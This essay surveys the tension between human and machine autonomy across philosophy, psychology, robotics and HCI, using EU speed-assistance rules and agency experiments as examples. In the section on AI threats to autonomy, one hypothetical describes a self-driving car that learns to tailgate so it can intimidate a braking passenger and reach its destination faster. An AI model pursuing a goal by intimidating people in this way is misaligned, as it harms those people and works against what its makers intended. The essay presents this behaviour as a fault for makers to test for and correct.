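# Human autonomy and machine autonomy: how they conflict, and how the conflict differs between settings

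## What the conflict is and where the question comes from

Human autonomy means that people govern their own lives by values and reasons they accept as their own. Machine autonomy is a system's ability to operate without human input while it runs. The two can conflict when a machine acts on a matter that a person might have wanted to decide, or when it influences the person's later choices. Researchers in philosophy, psychology, computing and human-computer interaction (HCI, the study and design of how people use computers) have written about this conflict, though they often mean different things by "autonomy".

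A car that slows when its driver wants to speed is a small, everyday example of this conflict. New cars in the European Union must carry intelligent speed assistance, which takes the speed limit from road signs and map data and reacts when the driver exceeds it. The Council of the EU (2021) gave the starting dates as 6 July 2022 for new vehicle types and 7 July 2024 for all new vehicles. Manufacturers may fit a version that only warns the driver, but the strongest version slows the car. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021), that version must begin to cut engine power within 1.5 seconds of the car passing the limit, and the driver can cancel the cut by pressing the accelerator harder. The driver can also switch the system off, but it comes back on at the next start.

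Four researchers in the back seat would probably ask four different questions about this.

Speed assistance raises the question of who should decide how fast a car goes. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) requires that drivers be able to exceed the speed that the system prompts. The moral answer is less obvious than the legal one. Speeding endangers people outside the car, so the driver's wishes cannot be all that matters. Those wishes may also conflict with each other. Someone who is late for work may want to go faster, yet on a calmer day approve of a car that holds them back.

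A psychologist would ask how the slowing feels and what the driver then does. The Commission evidently expected some irritation. It told manufacturers to hold the car's speed as close to the limit as possible, and it capped the warning sounds in the milder versions at five seconds, in both cases to minimise driver annoyance. An irritated driver may get into the habit of switching the system off at every start, and so lose its protection. The Commission also ordered manufacturers to report how much people drive with the system on, with it off, and with the limit overridden. Those figures record what drivers do, but not whether they feel pushed around.

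The engineer who writes the software has the difficult task of deciding when the system should act. The car reacts to what the Commission calls the perceived speed limit, which is the system's own estimate and can be wrong. A system passes the real-world driving test if it finds the correct limit over at least 90% of the total distance and at least 80% of the distance on each of three types of road. The engineer also has to decide when the system resumes after an override, for example when the car drops back to the limit or enters a zone with a lower one.

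An HCI designer would look at the pedal and the switches, and ask how much harder the driver should have to press to override the system. The Commission ruled out designs in which the driver can override the system only by flooring the accelerator, and it required that switching the system back on take no more actions than switching it off. A driver who has to get out of a lorry's way has no time to search a menu, so the freedom to overrule the car is of little use if the control is slow or hard to find.

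The answers depend on one another. If the software often mistakes the speed limit, the case for giving the driver the final decision is stronger. If drivers switch the system off because it irritates them, the timing and the pedal need improving regardless of who should make the final decision.

### Self-government and a vacuum cleaner's independence

*Robot Autonomy vs. Human Autonomy* (Formosa, 2021) defines autonomy in its broadest sense as "self-rule". The ancient Greeks used the word mainly for cities and states that governed themselves, and philosophers did not tie it to the individual's power of reason until Kant. In the plain sense, a person is autonomous to the extent that they run their life by their own values, though theories differ over what makes a value a person's own. A person can fall short of this because somebody else interferes or because they never had much to choose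 from.

A robot vacuum is autonomous in a different sense. *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction* (Kim, Anthis and Sebo, 2024) gives the Roomba as an example of a robot that can clean an assigned area without any human intervention. Its owner can start it and go out while it finds its way around the furniture. But it does not govern itself as a person does. Unlike its owner, it cannot adopt clean floors as an aim, weigh that aim against other values or decide that the cleaning can wait.

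Machine autonomy comes in degrees. Formosa says it increases with the range of environmental inputs a machine can respond to and the range of conditions in which it can act without a person's input at that moment. A robot vacuum that can handle cables, rugs and a dog has more autonomy than one that can handle only a bare room. Most roboticists who define the word mean something similar. Kim and colleagues reviewed 500 papers on human-robot interaction and found that 235 stated or implied a definition of autonomy. In 178 of those, the definition was based on how little a human operator is involved while the robot runs. Another 238 papers used the word only as a label, as in "autonomous vehicle", without defining it.

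According to Funk and Coeckelbergh (2019), people use "autonomy" descriptively in technical contexts, to report how a device works, but normatively when they talk about human life and society, to express a judgement about how things ought to be. Calling a person autonomous usually implies that other people owe them something, such as asking before interfering. Formosa makes the related point that respecting people's autonomy requires their consent, while no such requirement applies to machines, at least for now.

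The conflict is therefore lopsided. An owner who carries the vacuum to another room reduces its autonomy but wrongs nobody. When there is a serious claim on the machine's side of a dispute, it generally belongs to other people. In the case of the car, those people are the pedestrians whom a slower driver is less likely to kill and the legislators who decided to protect them.

### Agency, automation and control

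Writers often use "agency" as if it meant the same as autonomy. Agency is the capacity to act and have effects, whether or not the actor governs its own aims. A driver with a robber's gun at their head still steers and brakes, and so has agency but very little autonomy. According to Kim and colleagues, the most common sense of the word outside robotics is also the minimal one, in which an agent is merely a system that takes action. A robot vacuum is an agent in that sense. Usage within robotics varies, and some researchers define agency to include a degree of autonomy.

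Automation means having a machine do all or part of a task that a person would otherwise do. The term doesn't specify how independently the machine works. A washing machine automates most of the laundry but has little autonomy, because it runs much the same cycle whatever happens around it.

Control is power over what happens, and a person can have either control or autonomy without the other. A taxi passenger has no control over the wheel, but the car goes where the passenger chose to go. A delivery driver may have full control of the wheel but no say in the route, the hours or how fast the round must be finished. Still, Formosa holds that people's sense of autonomy depends partly on having some control over how they pursue their choices, free from excessive oversight. How much control they need, and over which details, differs between a taxi and a hospital.

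### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers, roboticists and military lawyers use the image of a loop to describe a person's place in a machine's decisions. Formosa defines the possible positions by what the person must, may or cannot do, and illustrates them with an imaginary household robot.

- With a human in the loop, a person must decide before the machine acts. The robot gives advice about which clothes to buy, but only when its owner explicitly asks.
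- With a human on the loop, a person may decide, and the machine goes ahead if they do not. The robot judges that its owner has fallen and calls the emergency services unless the owner stops it within ten seconds.
- With a human out of the loop, a person cannot decide. The robot regularly sends its location to the manufacturer, and the owner has no way to prevent this.

All three examples concern the same robot, so the labels apply to particular decisions. Calling a whole system "human-in-the-loop" can obscure how much it does without anyone's permission. With speed assistance, the label also depends on the version. The version that cuts engine power puts the driver on the loop, because the car acts first and the driver can cancel, while the versions that only beep or vibrate leave any change of speed to the driver.

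The labels also describe a person's formal position, which may differ from what happens in practice. An owner who has dropped to the floor to look for a shoe can respond within ten seconds, but an unconscious owner can't, although little harm results here because the default is the safe option. Formosa adds that people tend to rely too heavily on automated advice. Someone who approves every recommendation without looking is formally in the loop, but the machine acts with little or no oversight.

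### The 2020 workshop and the 2021 collection

Several groups of researchers took up the subject at about the same time. In September 2019, 39 information-systems researchers met at Loughborough University in England to discuss human freedom and intelligent machines. *What Is It About Humanity That We Can't Give Away*, by Coombs, Stacey and colleagues, summarised the participants' views and described growing tensions between "human freedoms and machine controls".

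A workshop at NordiCHI 2020, the Nordic conference on HCI, held online that October, was about human autonomy and machine autonomy. It was needed, Sankaran, Zhang and colleagues (2020) explained in *Respecting Human Autonomy through Human-Centered AI*, because people increasingly have to hand decisions to "smart" systems, and are monitored and guided in their actions by complex technologies that they neither fully understand nor control. In the call for participation, on Utrecht University's *HUMAN-AI workshop at NordiCHI2020* (2020), the organisers invited HCI researchers, designers, engineers, social scientists and policy makers to identify "areas of friction between human and machine autonomy" in everyday settings such as healthcare, driving and e-commerce. A second workshop at the conference, whose paper was Bratteteig, Saplacan and colleagues' *Strengthening human autonomy in the era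 of autonomous technology* (2020), had a similar concern. Its organisers asked how designers could build interactive systems that let people "govern their own lives", in the words of the University of Oslo announcement.

The first workshop led to a collection of articles with the same title, published in 2021 in *Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence* and some of its sister journals. In the editorial, *Respecting Human Autonomy through Human-Centered AI*, Väänänen, Sankaran and colleagues acknowledged that autonomous systems have many advantages, such as automating redundant tasks and improving predictions. They wrote that it was still unclear how the tension between human and machine autonomy varies between applications and how researchers from different disciplines view it.

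One of the seven articles gave a philosophical account of autonomy. The others dealt with electricity systems, drone traffic, decision support in critical care, everyday applications such as social media and car navigation, physical collaboration with robots, and home automation. None was about workers who take instructions from software, or about AI agents that carry out errands for a user. Most dealt with a single setting, so the question of how the conflict differs between settings remained largely open.

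### What four disciplines call autonomy

The meaning of "autonomy" varies roughly by discipline. Philosophers, psychologists and HCI researchers mostly use the word for the autonomy of a person. In computing and robotics it usually refers to the machine, which loses autonomy when a human operator has to step in. An engineer may therefore describe a change to a product as a gain in autonomy while a psychologist describes the same change as a loss.

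Even researchers in the same field can mean different things by "autonomy". Kim and colleagues cite one study in which greater robot autonomy led to more trust in the robot and another in which it led to less. They suggest that both results can be right, because the first study seems to have measured autonomy by how little people intervened and the second by how capable the robot's reasoning was. The table gives a common usage in each discipline, but individual researchers depart from it.

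| Discipline | What it calls autonomy | What it counts as a loss | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy | A person's self-government by values that are their own | Manipulation, coercion, or too few worthwhile options | Formosa |
| Psychology | Acting willingly and endorsing one's own actions | Acting under outside pressure, for instance to avoid punishment | Kim and colleagues |
| Computing and robotics | A machine's operation without human input while it runs | A human operator has to intervene | Kim and colleagues |
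| HCI | A user's independence from the computer's restrictions | Too little choice, control or opportunity to decide | Kim and colleagues; Väänänen and colleagues |

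## Human autonomy as self-government

If autonomous people live by their own values, philosophers have to explain what makes a value someone's own, since everyone takes many of their values from parents, teachers and friends. On procedural theories, this depends on how the person came to hold the value or how they regard it, whatever the value is. On substantive theories, the person must also hold the right sort of value, or at least have a certain respect for themselves. People who are happy to let somebody else decide may therefore count as autonomous on one kind of theory but not the other, and the same applies to people who are happy to let software decide.

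### Desires about desires

Harry Frankfurt, an American philosopher, published one of the most influential procedural theories in 1971. He meant it as a theory of free will, but writers on autonomy adopted it as a model of autonomy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*. Sider defines its terms in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*. A first-order desire is a desire to do a certain thing, and a second-order desire is a desire to have a first-order desire. A person's will is the desire that produces action. Someone has a second-order volition when they want a particular desire to be their will.

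A novelist writing about gambling might want to feel the pull of the roulette table without wanting to place a bet. She has a second-order desire, because she wants to have the craving, but not a second-order volition, because she does not want it to move her to act. Frankfurt bases autonomy on second-order volitions. On his theory, people act autonomously when they want to be moved by the desire that does move them and side with it wholeheartedly. A smoker who lights up while wishing he could resist does not meet this standard, even though nobody is making him smoke. Frankfurt calls someone who does not care which of their desires moves them a "wanton". Wantons may be clever at getting what they want, but they never consider whether they should want it.

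Software that relies on clicks can miss this difference. Laitinen and Sahlgren's *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy* (2021) points out that recommender systems typically track only first-order desires. A gaming addict who is trying to stop may therefore keep getting recommendations for new games. A button for refusing such content would at least let him act on his desire to stop wanting it.

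John Christman's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2003) reviews two objections to this approach. The first concerns what it means to identify with a desire. If it means only admitting that the desire is mine, an addict can do that and still be helpless. If it means approving of the desire, I lack autonomy in every trait I am not proud of, including those that other people rightly hold me responsible for. The second is that a person's second-order desires may come from the same bad upbringing as their other desires. Checking them would take a third-order desire, which would itself need checking, and so on without end.

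### Christman's test

Christman's own theory deals with the regress by looking at the person's history. As Formosa summarises it, people are autonomous when they act from values that they would not revise if they became aware of the influences behind them. Suppose a student wants to be a surgeon, and then learns that her parents deliberately praised her only when she talked about medicine. On this theory, the ambition is her own if she would keep it after learning this, but not if she would come to see it as something her parents had planted in her.

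The student does not have to go through this exercise, because the test concerns what she would think if she did. But she must be able to reflect without distortion. This condition is meant to stop the regress by replacing the search for ever higher desires with a requirement on how she reflects. Christman also does not expect people to be able to change everything about themselves. Nobody chooses their native language, for example, and most people are comfortable with it. A person lacks autonomy over such a feature only if, on reflection, they would feel it as a burden from outside and could not change it.

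The test is hard to apply because people are bad at predicting how they would react to information they do not have, and someone who cannot find out what influenced them cannot check their prediction.

### People who accept their own subordination

The philosopher Thomas Hill described a woman he called the Deferential Wife. She buys the clothes her husband likes, invites the guests he wants, and moves to a new city for his career. She tends not to form interests of her own, and when she does, she thinks they matter less than his. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, Andrea Westlund pointed out that this woman seems to identify wholeheartedly with her deference. She is therefore autonomous on Frankfurt's theory, a conclusion many feminist philosophers reject.

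Adaptive preferences, which people fit to the options they have, raise a similar difficulty. Jon Elster's example is the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides that he does not want them. Elster thought this happened unconsciously, to avoid the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. Martha Nussbaum describes Vasanti, a poor working woman in India who thought that her husband's violence was painful and bad but simply part of a woman's lot. If people can come to want whatever they are likely to get, their satisfaction is weak evidence that they govern their own lives.

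In 2000 Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar brought feminist work on these problems together under the name "relational autonomy". Relational theorists argue that people learn to think and choose through other people, and so reject the picture of the autonomous person as self-sufficient. In causal versions, relationships and social conditions help autonomy develop or prevent it from developing, while in constitutive versions the right social conditions are part of what autonomy is. Marina Oshana, for example, holds that autonomous people have actual power over the choices that matter to the direction of their lives, so even a contented slave is not autonomous.

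Mackenzie and Stoljar hold that an oppressive upbringing harms people by making them less able to assess the norms they live by. Substantive theorists conclude that a purely procedural test of autonomy is not enough. Stricter versions of their view limit what a person can autonomously want, so that nobody can autonomously prefer to be a slave. Weaker versions do not limit what a person can autonomously want, but require an attitude such as self-respect or a sense of one's own worth. The Deferential Wife is not autonomous under either version.

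The usual reply is that substantive theorists must then justify their choice of values. Formosa mentions Kantians, who hold that autonomous people act from respect for the dignity of all rational agents. Other people start from other values, and there is no neutral way to settle which values are correct. Uma Narayan describes the Sufi Pirzadi, a community of women in India who live in relative seclusion and wear veils in public. They acknowledge that this limits their education and movement and makes them dependent on men, but they also value the propriety and standing it gives them. A theorist who denies that they are autonomous overrules women who have thought about their situation. The denial also removes one of the main reasons for not interfering with them for their own good.

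Procedural theorists add that their test may be harder to pass than critics assume. A woman whose upbringing really prevents her from reflecting on her role would fail Christman's test too. The reply about values is also less effective against the weaker substantive theories, since people who disagree about almost everything else might still agree that autonomy requires self-respect. Serene Khader and McGill suspect that the two sides disagree partly because they want different things from the concept. Defenders of substantive theories often want it to express the need for liberation, while proceduralists want it also to take account of how people in bad conditions see themselves.

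### Competence, authenticity and options

Most of the rival theories include a condition of competence, which covers rational thought, self-control and freedom from systematic self-deception. Formosa adds the ability to imagine oneself being otherwise, and attitudes such as trust in one's ability to carry out a plan. Most theories also include a condition of authenticity, which requires that a person's values and desires really be their own. Frankfurt, Christman and the substantive theorists disagree mainly about this second condition.

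Autonomy also requires adequate options. Joseph Raz imagined a man alone in a dark pit who can eat, sleep or scratch his left ear, either now or a little later. The man may be rational and his desires may be his own, but he has almost nothing to decide. Another trivial option, such as scratching his right ear, would not help. Laitinen and Sahlgren agree with Raz that once people have a sufficient range of worthwhile options, adding more does not make them more autonomous.

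Whether a restriction violates a person's autonomy also depends on the importance of what they lose. Charles Taylor compared restrictions on religious practice with having to stop at red traffic lights. A commuter may stop at a dozen lights a day and worship only once a week, but hardly anyone thinks the lights are the greater threat. Laitinen and Sahlgren infer that nobody can judge what violates autonomy without some view of what is important in human life. Procedural theorists also need such a view to decide which losses are serious, which weakens the complaint that only substantive theories depend on contested values.

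### Six aspects of autonomy

Laitinen and Sahlgren try to be as inclusive as possible. They count five aspects as part of autonomy itself and add the resources people need for it.

- Capacities are the abilities to form one's own values and act on them. Children have them as potential, which a bad upbringing can leave undeveloped.
- Duties of others arise from those capacities, including undeveloped ones. Otherwise an oppressor could escape blame by making sure that his victims never became autonomous.
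- Respect from others means that they recognise a person as able to run their own life.
- Self-respect is the person's own recognition of the same thing. People who hear often enough that they cannot decide for themselves may come to believe it.
- Exercise means actually leading a self-governed life. Someone with every ability and opportunity can still obey blindly or follow each passing whim.
- Resources include money, legal rights, information and a culture that offers worthwhile ways to live. Like oxygen, they are necessary for autonomy without being part of it.

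The list is useful for describing how a technology affects people, because one product can help with one aspect of autonomy and harm another. Software that plans a disabled user's journeys may give them many more options while speaking to them like a child. The list is less useful for deciding whether the user is better off overall, because Laitinen and Sahlgren give no method for weighing the aspects against each other.

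### What a machine ought to be like

Only a moral agent can give or withhold respect, and Laitinen and Sahlgren hold that present AI systems are not moral agents. A navigation app therefore cannot literally respect or disrespect its user. But people can still judge the app, unlike a river that blocks their way, by what Laitinen and Sahlgren call "ought-to-be" norms. A clock ought to show the time, and one that does not is defective, though it has broken no duty. In the same way, an AI system ought to be such that it does not obstruct human autonomy.

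To find out what this requires, Laitinen and Sahlgren first ask what duties a person would have towards those affected in the same situation, then require the machine to function as if it had those duties. For instance, a person ought not to deceive a customer, so a sales program ought to be one that does not deceive customers. The parallel is imperfect, because a person need not sacrifice their own life for a stranger, while a machine presumably has no such claim to preserve itself.

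The real duties fall on people. Clockmakers ought to make clocks that work, and sellers ought to warn buyers about unreliable ones. For AI systems, Laitinen and Sahlgren divide responsibility among engineers, salespeople, users, maintenance staff and legislators. They do not say how much each should bear. With so many people responsible, each may leave the work to the others.

Paternalism, or deciding for adults for their own good, normally violates their autonomy. Laitinen and Sahlgren accept it only if the person would otherwise suffer substantial harm, the interference is highly likely to prevent that harm, the benefits outweigh the risks, and no less restrictive method would work. Suppose meal-ordering software blocks a dish containing nuts because the customer has a severe allergy. The harm is serious and blocking the order would probably prevent it. But the customer may be ordering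 for a guest, and a clear warning might work just as well. If it would, the software should give the warning and let the order through.

### Two ways in which AI can threaten autonomy

AI can affect what people believe and want, or what they are able to do about it. The first threatens authenticity. Manipulation is the obvious case, but people's preferences can also adapt to a selection that nobody designed to manipulate them. Streaming and shopping sites have to filter what they show, because no one could look through all of it. Suppose a woman from an ethnic minority in the United States mostly sees the fashions and faces of the white majority. She may gradually come to prefer them, or to think less of her own appearance. On Christman's theory, this is a problem because she cannot see what the software left out, so she is in a poor position to reflect on its influence. On a substantive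 theory, the selection may be objectionable in itself.

AI can threaten what people can do without changing their convictions. For example, a government can deter people from protesting by using facial recognition to identify those who do. Protesters need limits on who may use facial recognition and for what purposes, and explaining how a recommender system works would not help them. AI can also widen people's options, such as by making healthcare easier to access.

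Remedies also depend on whether the problem comes from the people who use a system or from how the system pursues its goal. A company that uses AI to exploit customers' weaknesses has chosen both the aim and the method, and rules on use can address that. The second kind of problem arises in a hypothetical case from AI safety research, in which two self-driving cars are travelling along a lane too narrow for overtaking. A nervous passenger in the front car keeps braking, which delays the car behind, but stops braking whenever that car comes close, for fear of a collision. The second car's software, trained to reach its destination quickly, might learn to drive close on purpose. Nobody would have asked it to intimidate the passenger, so its makers would need to test for the behaviour and correct it.

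### A person content to let software choose

A woman might happily let software choose her meals, her news and her route to work. She set it up to save time, knows roughly how it works, has plenty of alternatives and can stop whenever she likes. All these theories would probably count her as autonomous. She wants to be moved by her wish to leave these choices to software, which meets Frankfurt's condition. She would not object to anything in the history of that wish, which meets Christman's. Saving time is not servile, so she passes the substantive tests, and she keeps the actual power that Oshana requires. Laitinen and Sahlgren say that deciding to delegate a task can itself be an autonomous act, especially if it frees time for something more meaningful.

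Even on Frankfurt's account, her contentment alone would not make her autonomous. If she had drifted into the habit and did not care whether she wanted to live this way, she would be what he calls a wanton about meals, news and routes.

The theories would conflict if restaurants paid for a place in her meal plan and she would be angry to find out. She would still be autonomous on Frankfurt's theory, because she wholeheartedly wants the desires that now move her, but not on Christman's, at least about food. Substantive theorists would probably agree with Christman, since most of them also require authenticity.

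Now suppose that nobody pays for anything, but she relies on software because her family taught her that her opinions were worthless. She knows this and still endorses relying on the software. She is again autonomous on Frankfurt's theory, and also on Christman's unless her upbringing has left her unable to think clearly about that upbringing. She is not autonomous on a theory that requires self-respect, and this is the real disagreement between procedural and substantive theories.

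Finally, suppose she thinks well of herself and likes the software, but her health insurer will not let her turn it off. Frankfurt and Christman can still call her autonomous, because she endorses the arrangement and does not feel burdened by it. For Oshana, her autonomy depends on how much of her life the software controls. Having no say in what she eats for dinner is a small loss of power, but she would no longer be autonomous if she also had no say in where she went or what she read.

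Taylor's point about traffic lights suggests that her three choices need different treatment. Few people care which of two similar streets they take to work. Meals matter more to someone who keeps a religious diet. News probably matters most, because it affects how she votes and what she believes, including about the companies that make her software. To pass Christman's test, she needs to be able to learn what has influenced her, and a program that chooses her news has some control over whether she does.

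## Autonomy as it is felt: motivation, resistance and the sense of control

Philosophers ask whether people govern their own lives, while psychologists more often ask whether people feel that they do, and how they behave when they lack that feeling. Self-determination theory deals with people's reasons for acting, reactance theory with their response when a freedom is threatened, and research on the sense of agency with the feeling of having caused something. A machine can strengthen one feeling of autonomy while weakening another.

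### Acting willingly

The American psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan began developing self-determination theory in the 1970s. According to the theory, everyone has a psychological need for autonomy, as well as for competence and close relationships. People act autonomously when they endorse what they are doing, whether because they enjoy it or think it worthwhile. They do not have to act alone, so a man with a bad hip who gladly accepts a lift to the shops is acting autonomously. He would be less autonomous if he drove himself only because his daughter would otherwise call him lazy.

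Psychologists usually measure this kind of autonomy with questionnaires about people's reasons. In the 1980s Ryan and James Connell asked schoolchildren why they did their homework. A child might do it to stay out of trouble, to avoid feeling guilty, to understand the subject or for fun. Researchers can combine the answers into a single autonomy score, which the first two reasons lower and the last two raise. They could also ask employees why they follow a scheduling program's plan. HCI researchers have adapted the theory for technology, for instance in the METUX model.

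People can only report the reasons they know about. The woman whose meal plan contained paid placements might say she follows it because she likes it, and so score high on autonomy while failing Christman's test.

### Wanting a freedom back

In 1966 Jack Brehm, another American psychologist, published his theory of reactance, the urge to restore a freedom that seems threatened. People feel it only about freedoms they think they have, and more strongly when the freedom is important to them or the threat is large. They may do the forbidden thing, get angry with whoever forbade it, or want the lost option more than before. In an early experiment, Brehm and his colleagues told students that they could choose a record to keep, then announced that one of the records was unavailable. The students then rated that record more highly, whereas Elster's fox thought less of the grapes he couldn't reach.

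Some questionnaires measure how prone a person is to reactance, for example by asking whether regulations make them want to resist. Others measure the response to a particular message by recording how angry people feel and what objections come to mind.

The theory suggests that drivers who are used to choosing their own speed will resent a car that slows them down. Someone who learned to drive in such a car might not, because they never thought of that freedom as theirs. Resistance could therefore fade over the years even if drivers gain no more control. A driver's anger also doesn't show whether the freedom to speed was worth having.

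### Mixed feelings about autonomous robots

Robots that act on their own initiative seem to attract people and put them off at the same time. In *Robocalypse?*, Stapels and Eyssel (2021) summarise earlier research in which people associated a robot's autonomy with intelligence and with less work for themselves, but also saw autonomous robots as a threat to their safety and to what makes humans distinctive. People who felt physically threatened were more likely to oppose robotics research. Reactance could explain only part of this hostility, since a robot can make people feel less special without restricting what they do.

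If autonomy strengthens both kinds of opinion, people should feel more torn about a more autonomous robot. Stapels and Eyssel tested this with 163 German university students, who read about a household robot called VIVA. In one version VIVA waited for its owner to ask for music, and in the other it detected the owner's nod and suggested some. The students then listed good and bad things about having VIVA at home. Stapels and Eyssel scored how torn each student was as (P + N)/2 − |P − N|, where P is the number of good points and N the number of bad ones. A student who listed five of each would score 5, while one who listed ten good points and no bad ones would score −5.

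The lists were about equally mixed in the two groups, with average scores of 2.12 for the less autonomous robot and 2.02 for the more autonomous one. Students reported feeling more torn about the more autonomous robot (4.27 against 3.96 on a seven-point scale), but this difference was no longer statistically significant once Stapels and Eyssel controlled for how readily each student used technology. The test was weak because the students hardly noticed the difference between the robots, rating the autonomy of one at 4.55 out of 7 and the other at 4.18.

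In the lists, assistance was by far the most common good point, with 241 mentions. Loss of autonomy, which included depending on the robot, was the second most common bad point, with 81 mentions, behind privacy. People may therefore want a robot's help and also worry about relying on it. Only 26% of the students said they would like to live with VIVA.

### Timing an action and its effect

The sense of agency is the feeling that one's own action caused an outcome. Researchers can ask people to rate it, but Wen, Kuroki and Asama (2019) point out in *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* that people who notice that an experiment has several conditions tend to rate each one differently, even if they feel much the same in all of them.

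Intentional binding is an indirect measure of the sense of agency. In the original experiment, which Patrick Haggard and colleagues published in 2002, people pressed a key and heard a tone a quarter of a second later. They used a fast-moving clock hand to report when each event happened. They placed the press later and the tone earlier than when either occurred alone, so the interval seemed shorter than it was. When magnetic stimulation of the brain made the finger move, the interval seemed longer. Many researchers concluded that a shorter perceived interval indicated a stronger sense of agency. In later experiments, people often estimate the interval directly instead of using a clock.

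### Thirteen people and an autopilot

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, used interval estimates to study what happens as an autopilot takes over more of a task. Their thirteen participants came from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA but had no particular expertise in controlling an aircraft. Each watched an aircraft follow its route on a screen until another aircraft got in the way. The system always detected the conflict, and it took over the remaining steps one at a time: choosing a new heading, entering it with a scroll wheel and pressing a button to put it into effect.

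| Level of automation | Who chooses the heading | Who enters it | Who puts it into effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full operator control | Participant | Participant | Participant |
| Automatic decision | System | Participant | Participant |
| Automatic decision and entry | System | System | Participant |
| Full automatic control | System | System | System |

After 750, 1,500 or 2,250 milliseconds, a message showed whether the manoeuvre had worked. Participants estimated this delay on a scale from 0 to 3 seconds. Everyone completed nine trials at each level, with the levels in random order. After each set of nine, they rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt that they had caused the manoeuvre.

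Participants' estimates of the delay rose significantly with each level of automation. The effect was large (a partial eta squared of 0.69, on a scale from 0 to 1), but it appeared only at the two longer delays, not at 750 milliseconds. Participants' ratings of how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre fell at each level. Berberian and colleagues correlated each participant's estimates and ratings across the four levels and found an average correlation of −0.84, so longer estimates went with lower ratings.

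Full automation is the hardest level to interpret because participants had no button to press and instead timed the delay from a green light and a sound. But at the other three levels they pressed the same button, and the delay still seemed longer when the system had made the earlier choices. This suggests that deciding what to do, as well as doing it, contributes to the feeling of control. The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because it rests on only four pairs of numbers per person, and two measures that both change steadily with automation will correlate even if they are otherwise unrelated.

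### Help that makes people feel more in control

Automation can also make people feel more in control. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* (Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian, 2022) describes a game in which players moved a dot and the computer ignored their wrong commands. When the dot responded late, which made the game very difficult, players felt more in control with this help than when the computer obeyed every command. In a similar experiment, players still felt this way even when the experimenters told them that the computer was responsible for their better results. People apparently judge how much control they have partly by how good the results are.

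Ueda and colleagues found that low to medium levels of automation strengthened the sense of agency, while levels above 90% weakened it even though performance kept improving (cited in Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian, 2023, *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control and acceptability*). The sense of agency also depends on the person's involvement. Pagliari and colleagues review experiments in which people felt more agency when they had more options, and less when somebody ordered them to act.

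Vantrepotte and colleagues also examined reliability. They analysed data from 34 people who avoided a cloud of moving dots by pressing a left or right arrow key. In some trials people chose the key themselves, and in others they had to press the key the system chose. The system was less accurate than the participants, about as accurate, or more accurate. In half the trials it displayed how confident it was. A sound followed each key press. Participants underestimated the delay before the sound by 159 milliseconds on average with the least reliable system and by 127 milliseconds with the most reliable. The difference appeared only when the system displayed its confidence. Vantrepotte and colleagues suggest that people put more effort into the task when they can tell that the help is poor, and that this effort strengthens binding.

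In *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions*, Limerick, Coyle and Moore (2014) expect reliability to increase the sense of agency for input devices such as keyboards and speech interfaces, which carry out the user's choices. Reliable advice could still reduce the sense of agency, because it gives the user less reason to make a choice.

Two of the results with the dots are hard to reconcile with the aircraft experiment, even though Berberian worked on both. Binding was slightly stronger when the system chose the key than when the participant did (151 milliseconds against 137, just short of statistical significance). The most reliable system produced the weakest binding, but participants preferred it, so they did not seem to mind having less felt control, if that is what binding measures. They rated that system's usefulness at 67 out of 100, against 45 for the least reliable.

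### Doubts about binding

Binding may not depend on voluntary action. *The sense of agency in near and far space*, a 2026 review, describes a virtual-reality experiment in which people switched on a light bulb either by pressing a key themselves or by having someone else push their finger down. The experiment found no evidence that binding differed between the two, and in both cases it was stronger than when people merely watched one event follow another. According to *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding a psychophysiological study*, published in 2024, a growing body of research suggests that binding comes from the link between cause and effect, whether or not anyone acted intentionally.

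Binding and ratings can also give different results. In the first experiment of another virtual-reality study from 2026, *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting*, people reported more agency when they moved voluntarily, but their time estimates showed no stronger binding. The two measures did not correlate significantly. One possible reason is that each person's virtual body, or avatar, stayed still while they moved.

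Haggard, who also worked on the aircraft experiment, now describes binding as a debated measure in *Intentional binding decreases during learning* (Seghezzi, Parés-Pujolràs and Haggard, 2025). Across four experiments on learning when to act, binding weakened as people learned, though only when the feedback was imprecise but stable and the sound they timed was irrelevant to the task. In other studies, people usually report more control as they improve. Still, the paper cites a 2019 meta-analysis which concluded that intentional action contributes to binding, along with other factors such as predictability.

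The interval estimates from the aircraft experiment are therefore weaker evidence of a lost sense of control than they seemed in 2012. This dispute does not affect the participants' own ratings. Pagliari and colleagues also report that people in a driving simulator felt less agency with assistance than when driving manually.

### Feeling in control and being in control

Even a perfect measure of felt control would not show how much control a person has. At some pedestrian crossings the lights follow a fixed timetable for part of the day, so pressing the button has no effect on them, though it may make the wait more bearable. Conversely, a phone prompt about whether a torch app may use the owner's location is an irritating interruption, but it gives the owner a real decision that the app's maker might otherwise have made for them.

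The dot game reproduced the effect of the crossing button in a laboratory, since players felt more in control while the computer discarded some of their commands. Pagliari and colleagues write that such illusions are common when people work with automated systems. They think creating them on purpose is ethically problematic but has a possible benefit, because operators who feel involved may stay alert enough to notice a fault. The benefit depends on what the operator can do about the fault. Someone who wrongly believes a button will stop a machine may be in more danger than someone who knows it won't and keeps clear.

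A little real control can greatly change how people feel about a machine. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to predict how well high-school students had done on a maths test, with a bonus for accuracy. Participants could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. In the first study, of 288 people, only 32% of those who could not change the model's forecasts chose to use it, compared with 76% of those who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73% of those who could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts.

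The second study, with 816 participants, varied the size of the permitted adjustment. Among people who could not change the model's forecasts, 47% chose to use the model, compared with 71% of those who could adjust the forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, 71% by up to 5 and 68% by up to 2. Cutting the permitted adjustment by four-fifths made no detectable difference. People who chose the model and could move its forecasts by up to 2 percentiles moved them by only 1.33 on average.

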